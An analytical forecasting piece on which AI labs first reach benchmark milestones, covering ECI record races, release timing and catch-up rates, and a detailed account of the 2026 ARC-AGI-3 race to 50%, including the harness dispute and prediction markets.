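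Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, have risen more slowly than scores on ARC-AGI-3, where the early lead lasted 40 days before OpenAI passed 50%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam in February 2025, up from roughly 9% for the previous best models. That put OpenAI more than halfway to a 50% milestone. Fourteen months later, There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, using the labs' own results, listed Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sixth with 41.4%.

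A slow climb does not always hurt the early leader. On the main set of FrontierMath problems, OpenAI reported 31.0% for GPT-5.1 and 40.3% for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro then reached a record 50% in March 2026. OpenAI gained about ten points from each release to the next and made all three within four months.

### How close the races were

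The median winning margin in the 14 ECI races was 51 days. The shortest was seven days, when Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o3 to a score of 144, and the longest was 161 days. (Dating Gemini 2.5 Pro from its experimental release in March 2025 would make its margin 22 days.) If one winning release had come 30 days later and nothing else had changed, another lab would have won in four of the 14 cases. A 60-day delay would have changed the winner in six. (The race to 134 is not one of them, because OpenAI's o1-preview also passed 134 on the day that o1-mini came out.)

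Some recent races on single benchmarks were closer than the median:

| Milestone | First lab | Second lab | Margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 90% | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro, 91.9% | OpenAI, GPT-5.2, 92.4% | 23 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 80% | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | OpenAI, GPT-5.2, 80.0% | 17 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 85% | OpenAI, GPT-5.5, 85.0% | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, 89.2% | 47 at most |
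| ARC-AGI-3, 50% | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 72.4% | 26 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* reported that Opus 4.5 was the first model past 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The GPQA scores come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, and Google DeepMind probably won that race. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, but the model also passed 50% with the standard harness, scoring 62.7%. All four races ended between November 2025 and September 2026, so they are weak evidence about margins in earlier years.

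On two of the four benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, the second lab to reach the milestone scored higher than the first. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond but came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro had passed 90%.

Margins mean less when scores approach the top of the scale. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 94.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 94.2%. Google was the first of the three labs to pass 94%, by 14 days, but a difference of 0.1 points is far too small to show which model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, which in that paper's terms means the best models score close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. The first lab to pass a milestone on a saturated benchmark may be first because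 of luck.

### Which races end up in the count

These tables include only milestones that some lab has reached, but a forecaster can't know in advance which milestones will be reached. If a question has a deadline, the early leader can fail to meet it without any rival getting there first, so its chance of winning is lower than the win rate from completed races suggests.

People also tend to choose milestones after seeing the results. A round number becomes memorable when a well-known model passes it, so a researcher who collects famous firsts will find many races that ended with a dramatic release. This could bias the count for or against the early leader. A single large jump past the milestone counts as a win for the early leader if no other lab had already passed the halfway point, and as a reversal if one had.

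Some well-known races are hard to include in the count under any rule. The official leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* shows only one model above 50%, at 54.8%, and the next at 46.5%. Labs also publish their own scores, sometimes using tools that the official test does not provide, so the leaderboard and the labs' announcements could give different winners. Whoever makes the count should choose which source to use before checking which lab benefits.

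FrontierMath's problems have changed since OpenAI reached 50%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that scores rose across the board in the corrected version of June 2026. A model that just missed 50% on the old problems might have reached 50% on the new ones. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions, which could give an early leader an advantage that release dates don't reflect. Epoch AI checked for this with GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those Epoch AI holds back. The difference was not statistically significant.

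Anthropic was the first lab to reach a score of 1500 on the Arena leaderboard, according to the market result in Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena*. But only the gaps between Arena ratings are meaningful, so 750 can't serve as a halfway point for identifying the early leader. A count that included this race would have to use the lab that led on a fixed date instead.

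OpenAI set most of the records during the 14 ECI races, and its wins are the main reason the overall rate is as high as 57%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned too few early leads into wins to support a separate rate for either.

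## How does a new model release change the odds?

Taking the lead improves a lab's chance of reaching the next milestone first, but often by less than the new ranking suggests, because the lab has just released its best finished model and its rivals may be about to release theirs. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each took the top ECI score from OpenAI twice between February 2024 and November 2025, and each time OpenAI set the next record. OpenAI followed eight of its own 13 records with another.

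### What to check when a model comes out

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, makes a good worked example. (These are September scores, so a forecaster in June would have had slightly different ones.)

A forecaster can start with the gap between the new model and each rival's best. Fable 5 scored 162.48, which put Anthropic 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI, 7.9 ahead of Google DeepMind and 10.4 ahead of xAI.

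The next step is to compare each gap with the rival's usual gains, meaning the number of points by which a new model beats the same lab's previous best. Six of OpenAI's eight gains since the start of 2025 were larger than its gap of 0.8 points. Only one of Google DeepMind's five gains would have closed its gap of 7.9 points, and none of xAI's four would have closed its gap of 10.4.

The last step is to estimate when each lab will improve again. OpenAI's median wait between improvements was 57 days, and its best model was 47 days old. Anthropic's median wait was 70 days, and it had just released a model. These numbers made OpenAI the favorite to set the next record, even though Anthropic was ahead.

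OpenAI released its next flagship before Anthropic did. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July but scored 161.06, slightly below OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 two weeks later, and no lab had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September.

The estimate of OpenAI's chances was too high partly because it relied on a list of gains, which leaves out the releases that brought none. OpenAI had released models on 15 dates between January 2025 and Fable 5's launch, and only six of those (40%) brought a gain of more than 0.8 points. Counting only the releases that brought gains raises that share to 75%. The right figure for a flagship is probably between the two, since many of the other releases were small, cheap models that had little chance of setting a record.

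### How often labs improve, and by how much

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how long labs take to beat their own best score on a benchmark. For each lab and benchmark, it averaged the gaps between the dates on which the lab's best score rose. The median wait was 2.57 months for OpenAI, 2.88 for Anthropic, 3.03 for xAI, 3.58 for Google and 4.75 for Meta.

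OpenAI's mean of 4.39 months was much longer than its median, so on some benchmarks it went a long time without improving. The method makes labs look a little faster than they are, because it drops any benchmark on which a lab improved fewer than twice. It also excludes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which receive far more entries than there are flagship releases, so the medians may not apply to those benchmarks.

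The ECI data allow a similar count that includes the size of each gain. This table covers January 2025 to 1 September 2026:

| Lab | Dates with a release | Improved its own best | Median wait (days) | Median gain (points) | Set the overall record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 | 8 | 57 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 9 | 70 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 | 6 | 81 | 2.0 | 2 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | 97 | 3.7 | 0 |

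Anthropic improved on its own best score more often than OpenAI did, and by slightly more each time. But it started 2025 about eight points behind, so Fable 5 was its only model to set an overall record.

Labs that release less often need bigger gains from each release to keep up. The ECI record has risen by 14 or 15 points a year, or roughly two points in the seven weeks that a model typically holds the lead. Over xAI's median wait of 97 days between releases, the record rises by about 3.7 points, which is also xAI's median gain per release. A typical xAI release therefore only stops the lab from falling further behind.

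Across the four labs, 26 of the 29 gains were larger than one point, 12 were larger than three, and seven were larger than five. A lab one point behind can therefore expect to catch up the next time it improves if the leader's score hasn't changed, while a lab five points behind needs an unusually large gain.

The time since a lab's last improvement should affect the forecast, because the waits between improvements are fairly regular. If a lab were equally likely to improve on any day, the standard deviation of its waits would be about equal to their average. OpenAI's waits averaged 62 days with a standard deviation of 26, and Anthropic's averaged 66 days with a standard deviation of 31. Labs don't keep to a timetable, though. By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had gone 131 days without beating GPT-5.5 Pro, longer than any of its eight completed waits.

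### Two close results in early 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February. In Epoch AI's July data, the two models were 0.3 points apart, and their 90% ranges overlapped almost completely. The September refit widened the gap to 1.2 points.

OpenAI's release improved on its previous best by only about one point, while Anthropic's improved by five or six, depending on the version of the index. Anthropic had been about five points behind before that day, so a forecaster should have raised its odds considerably, even though it did not take the lead.

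OpenAI still set the next two records, with GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. Anthropic took 70 days to improve on Opus 4.6, and then only by one point. It took the record in June. Anyone who took the February result to mean the race was even would have underestimated how quickly OpenAI could release another model.

The launch of GPT-5.4 put OpenAI well ahead of Google on one index but only level with it on another. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GPT-5.4 tied Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two weeks old. In the September ECI data, GPT-5.4 was 1.9 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro was 3.9 points ahead of Gemini.

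The two labs did not have equal prospects, even on the index where they tied. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4. Google DeepMind did not beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECI score until 13 August, almost six months after that model came out.

### Why rivals catch up

Good ideas spread quickly between labs. Researchers change jobs and read the same papers, and a successful product shows that an approach is worth the money. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, Anthropic needed 165 days to beat o1-mini's ECI score, and Google DeepMind needed about 200.

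The leading labs also have enough computing power to compete, and a modest advantage in computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI's July data include estimates, which it labels speculative, of the training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) for Grok 4 and GPT-5. They suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much as OpenAI, yet Grok 4 scored about three points lower. DeepSeek's V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5's score with perhaps a seventh of the compute, but not until April 2026, more than eight months later.

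Followers can also catch up by studying what a leading model does well, or even by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is a short lag, but it amounts to about eight ECI points, which is usually too large a gap for an open-weight lab to take the record with one ordinary release.

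Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI faster each time. It took 126 days to match GPT-5.2 Pro, 112 to match GPT-5.3 Codex, 96 to match GPT-5.4 Pro and 47 to match GPT-5.5 Pro. Google DeepMind took 245 days to match GPT-5.2 Pro and had not matched GPT-5.4 Pro by September.

### Why a lead can last

A leading lab may be able to use its lead to progress faster. Better models attract customers, whose money pays for more chips, and a lab can use its strongest model in its own research before anyone else has access to it.

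The evidence for this second advantage comes mainly from Anthropic, where the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a summary of the results by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

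Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable models do more research work, which adds to a lab's total research effort, which produces more capable models. The first link looks much stronger to Davidson after METR's assessment. The second is less certain, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage could slow the loop later. A small lead could grow if the loop is strong, but if computing power is the bottleneck, the lab with the most chips benefits, even if another lab has a better model.

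The blogger nostalgebraist argues for a simpler explanation of Anthropic's speedup in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024): OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, at different times. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later from large-scale reinforcement learning (training on tasks with rewards for success). On this view, Anthropic's faster progress is a late version of OpenAI's rather than the start of a lasting advantage.

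The ECI data roughly fit the claim about pace. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 22 points a year from there to Fable 5. But the second period ends on a large jump. If it is extended to 1 September 2026, after 12 weeks without an improvement, the rate falls to 17 points a year. OpenAI's rate from the end of September 2025 to 1 September 2026 was 13 points a year.

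A lab can also stay ahead on one skill without having the best model overall. When Anthropic's Opus 4.5 became the first model past 80% on SWE-bench Verified, its ECI score was three points below Gemini 3 Pro's. A release that barely changes the ECI can therefore greatly change the odds on a coding benchmark.

### What economists know about technology races

For decades, economists have studied whether leaders pull away from their rivals, mostly with models of firms racing for a patent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, argued that a leader has more to lose than a rival has to gain. If the leader earns 10 while it is alone, and each firm would earn 4 once the rival caught up, the leader stands to lose 6 and the rival to gain only 4, so the leader will pay more to get the next technology first.

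Jennifer Reinganum (1983) reached the opposite result in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* by assuming that no one knows when the breakthrough will come. The leader keeps earning 10 from its current product while it waits. If the new product would earn 12 for whichever firm invents it, the leader gains only 2 by inventing it, while the rival gains 12. The rival therefore tries harder and is more likely to overtake the leader.

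*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) shows that even a small lead can make a follower give up if the follower can never jump ahead and the leader sees its every move. A follower that can overtake in one step, or make progress in secret, has a reason to continue. AI labs are closer to the second case because they hide most of their work until release, one large jump can take the lead, and there is always another record to win.

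Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) tested the question on disk-drive makers between 1971 and 1988 and found that firms behind the leader were the most likely to bring out a better drive. The comparison is helpful because drive makers also competed on a single number, the amount of data that fit on a given area of disk.

The ECI record only partly matches Lerner's findings. When labs that were behind improved, their median gain was 2.5 points, compared with 1.7 for a leading lab. But Lerner studied how often firms improved, and on that measure the leader did better. OpenAI's median wait for an improvement while leading was about 56 days, shorter than any rival's. All six improvements by a leading lab were OpenAI's, so they may reflect OpenAI more than leaders in general.

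### Models that labs have not released

The public ranking leaves out models that labs have finished but not yet released. 新智元 listed three that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026. The newest, "Model 4", scored 178.6 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, while Claude Opus 5.5, its best public model in that comparison, scored 174.5. Because the index is Anthropic's own version, neither score is comparable to public ECI scores.

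Labs never release some of their internal models, including one that Anthropic trained in 2022. Safety testing, cost and a lack of chips to serve customers can hold a model back, and a lab may release a weaker version instead. A forecaster who hears about an unreleased model should therefore estimate the chance that the lab releases it before a rival reaches the milestone.

Forecasters also hear about some labs' unreleased models and not others'. Learning that Anthropic has a better unreleased model should raise Anthropic's odds, but by less than it first appears, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably have unreleased models too. Labs have a commercial reason to stay quiet. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When OpenAI published internal measurements, its chief scientist acknowledged in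 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

### Does faster pretraining make the base rates out of date?

Those measurements concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each step, the model assigns a probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower number means better predictions.

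OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Pretraining loss has been a poor guide to which lab leads. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In those years OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 29 points, and the lab held the lead most of the time. The gains came mostly from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

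Forecasters also can't use loss to rank the labs. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it can't be compared directly with another lab's curve because labs split text into different pieces and test on different data. Loss is more useful for judging whether one lab's next model will be a bigger step than its last.

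The acceleration may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the delayed improvements at once. If so, OpenAI's next few releases could bring unusually large gains before its progress slows again. If AI-assisted research is responsible instead, the faster pace could continue and spread to other labs.

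So far, the ECI has not sped up to match. The record rose 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for the period after April 2024. By 1 September it was almost three points below the trend line, though still within the expected range. One possible explanation, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports as a hypothesis from METR, is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which affects capability scores but not loss. The September data also end just before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they may miss the effect of the better pretraining.

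Faster progress would affect some base rates more than others. If all labs sped up by the same factor, they would tend to reach milestones in the same order, only sooner. The early leader's win rate of about half could still hold, but the seven-week median lead and the three-month retention rate would be too high. If labs still released models every two or three months, each release would bring a larger jump, and more milestones would go to labs that had seemed far behind.

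An uneven speedup is a bigger problem for forecasters. The retention rates depend heavily on OpenAI's record of regaining the lead, which dates from when Anthropic was improving more slowly. Since then, Anthropic has gained more ECI points than OpenAI, and OpenAI's pretraining has accelerated. Either change could make the old difference between the two labs misleading, so a forecaster should give the most weight to releases since late 2025 and be particularly cautious about OpenAI's 81% one-month retention rate.

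## What happened in the race to 50% on ARC-AGI-3?

OpenAI won the race on 2 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The benchmark was then 161 days old, and Anthropic had led for most of that time. But OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test the models, and under some readings of "first to 50%", another team won or the winner is still unclear.

### How the benchmark works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting. ARC Prize published 25 of the games, uses 55 as the semi-private set for testing commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its own competition.

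The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this formula for each completed level, apart from a cap on very efficient play:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median for the people who finished the level. If that figure is 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1% on the level. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number, at which point it could score at most 4%. Later levels count more than early ones, and the final score is the average across all the games.

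A model could therefore reach 50% by finishing every level with about 41% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline in half of the games and failing the rest completely.

### The verified records

| Date (2026) | Model | Lab | Score | Days since last record | New leading lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% | – | – |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% | 68 | No |
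| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% | 38 | Yes |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% | 15 | Yes |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% | 40 | Yes |

The 1 June date comes from a news digest that listed ARC Prize's post about Opus 4.8, so the record may be slightly older. ARC Prize dates GPT-6 to 2 September, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reported the result a day later.

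The first leader is debatable because ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April. At launch, eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. The change moved the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the new rules, Opus 4.6 had 0.50%, Gemini 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. None of these models could really play the games, so the order meant very little.

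The next two flagship models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings and reasoning traces from the two models. The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not the rule behind it. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 kept switching between theories.

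Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July. According to *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize tested it only at high effort because the testing window was short. Maximum effort would probably not have taken Opus 5 past 50%. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.14 times as much at maximum effort as at high effort, and the same gain would have put Opus 5 at about 35%.

ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 scores for Anthropic's Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 in June because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private tasks. ARC Prize has since published Fable 5's scores on the two older ARC-AGI benchmarks. It dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September, one day before GPT-6, so a verified score of 50% for that model could have made Anthropic the winner. There is little reason to assume Fable 5.1 would have scored that high, since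 it only matched Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, with about 90% each.

Google was closer than the list of records suggests. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the same date as GPT-6, scored 35.0%, more than Opus 5. Google first passed 50% on 13 October, when Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%.

### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of the people who built software around it. On 29 July, five days after Opus 5 took the record, OpenAI objected that this setup had put its model at a disadvantage.

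OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model eventually lost the record of its early moves.

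OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public set and Opus 5's from the semi-private set, where Sol had scored only 7.8%. If the two settings had raised that score by the same factor as on the public set, Sol would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with a better harness.

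ARC Prize first replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Its co-founder François Chollet then said, according to The Decoder, that harnesses are not allowed if they were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. General settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when labs use different settings, but accepted it as long as testers report the settings and costs clearly.

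By the time GPT-6 came out, ARC Prize had adopted two official harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the lab's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
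|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Adapter, Astra scored higher using no reasoning effort than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its scores tracked effort less closely with the Standard harness, where it scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. This may be partly chance, because ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies a single run with no averaging.

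Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the older, more restrictive setup. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected TNW's earlier coverage and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. That comparison may still slightly favor Astra if the Standard harness changed between July and September, but OpenAI passed 50% with either harness.

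### What outside teams achieved

Outside developers had passed 50% on the public games long before any lab did so in official testing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists these results, which the developers reported themselves:

| Date (2026) | System | Score on public games | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Read-Grep-Bash Agent | 50.2% | Not given |
| 18 May | Vision – Continual Learning v1 | 63.1% | $4,788 |
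| 1 July | OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| 9 July | NOOA, from Nvidia | 85.1% | $332 |
| 15 July | baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 |
| 29 July | Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |

A team at Duke University built the first of these systems. It let a model write Python code to search the record of its past moves, so the model did not have to fit every grid into its working memory. In ARC Prize's tests with Opus 4.6, the Duke harness raised the score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness.

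*ARC-AGI-3* treats that contrast as evidence that a harness tuned to a few games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. It also shows that the model could play some of the games when it had a better way to keep track of them. But memory and code tools were not enough by themselves. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with both, and it scored only 5.2% in May.

Public scores are hard to convert into official ones. In April, ARC Prize described the public games as much easier than the private ones, and Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% fit that description. But in November, the *Official Testing Policy* described the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

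### Who was first under each reading

| What counts | First past 50% | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Public games, any harness | Duke team, using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 13 March |
| Verified score, Standard harness | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (62.7%) | 2 September |
| Verified score, either harness | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (99.9%) | 2 September |
| Verified score, Standard harness, medium effort | Unclear; Astra scored 38.6% | After 2 September, if at all |
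| Verified score, run costing up to $10,000 | Unclear; Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332 | Unclear |

Under the loosest reading, the race ended 12 days before the benchmark's official launch. Anthropic would be the winner if credit goes to the model's developer, but no major lab would win if credit goes to the people who built the harness.

ARC Prize did not enforce its $10,000 cost limit against Astra. When the benchmark came out, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) described the limit as a way to stop labs from overwhelming the test with computing power. The limit was still in ARC Prize's written policy in late November, and the ARC Prize leaderboard notes from September also restricted the listing to systems below that cost. All 12 Astra runs in ARC Prize's table cost more, but ARC Prize still verified and published the scores. It had been stricter with OpenAI's expensive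 o3 result on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024.

If ARC Prize had enforced the $10,000 cap, the winner would depend on what other runs cost. Anthropic was the next lab to pass 50%, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. It would have won if its run cost less than the cap and no cheaper OpenAI model had already qualified. ARC Prize's results table doesn't show whether either condition was met, because it gives a single score for the whole GPT-6 family and omits costs.

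### What the prediction market expected

Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events. On 1 May 2026, its market *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave OpenAI 32%, Anthropic 26%, Google 23% and all others 18%. OpenAI, the eventual winner, was only slightly ahead of Anthropic, and only slightly above the 25% it would have had if the probability were split equally among the four answers.

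The rules named ARC Prize's verified leaderboard as the source but did not cover third-party harnesses around a lab's model. The market's creator raised the problem in April after reading about the Duke harness. The creator worried that counting such systems would reward whoever was quickest to get a harness verified, not whoever had the best model, and leaned toward counting only relatively plain language models.

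Traders disagreed. One argued that nobody could define a harness objectively, so the lab whose model first reached 50% should win. Another wanted to follow the leaderboard and credit the developer of the underlying model. A third option was to ban outside harnesses explicitly. The creator had still not made a final decision on 1 May, so the 18% for "Other" may have included some chance that an outside team would win with another lab's model.

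Astra passed 50% on the verified leaderboard without a third-party harness, so the market should resolve to OpenAI under any of the rules proposed in the dispute.

The scoring change also caused trouble for a related Manifold market, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* Its creator was "pretty annoyed", because people had already traded under the old rules and nobody outside ARC Prize could recalculate the private scores. The creator decided to use the new rules, which ARC Prize estimated added about half a point to scores. That is small compared with Astra's 12.7-point margin, although the effect could be larger for a model that completes more levels.

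### What a forecaster could have known in April

In April there was almost no evidence about which lab would win. Every model scored below 1%, and the leader depended on the version of the scoring rules. A forecaster could have favored OpenAI slightly for its record of frequent improvements on other benchmarks, which is close to what the market did. It would have been hard to justify much more confidence in any lab.

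There was better evidence that scores could rise quickly. The Duke result showed that an existing model could do far better with more help, and ARC Prize expected the best harness ideas to end up inside the labs' own products. On 1 May, traders on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* still saw only a 16% chance that a model would match the human baseline by the end of the year, but GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

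By June, the market on timing gave a 52% chance of reaching 50% before 2027. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* said on 9 July that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the recent trend continued.

### What a forecaster could have known in late July

Opus 5's release brought the record close to 50%. Its score of 30.2% is 0.8 units short of 50% on the logistic scale, about half as far as Sol and Opus 5 had each moved the record. OpenAI needed to gain about 2.5 units from Sol's official score to reach 50%.

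That official score probably understated OpenAI's position. By 29 July, forecasters knew that two ordinary settings had almost tripled Sol's score on the public games, and Chollet's reply suggested that ARC Prize might allow such settings in future tests. They also knew that ARC Prize had not tested Fable 5, so Anthropic's most capable models might not be able to compete.

Opus 5's lead on this benchmark may also have overstated its general advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. If targeted training explained much of Opus 5's jump, other labs could train their models the same way.

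Release timing favored OpenAI a little. Adding each lab's median wait between ECI improvements to the release dates of Sol and Opus 5 gives expected dates of 4 September for OpenAI and 2 October for Anthropic. The September date matched Astra's actual release partly by luck, since Sol had not improved OpenAI's best ECI score and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 well before October.

In late July, these facts would have supported roughly even odds between OpenAI and Anthropic, with a smaller chance for Google. A forecaster who looked only at the official scores, 30.2% against 7.8%, would have been too confident in Anthropic.

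## How can the resolution criteria change the winner?

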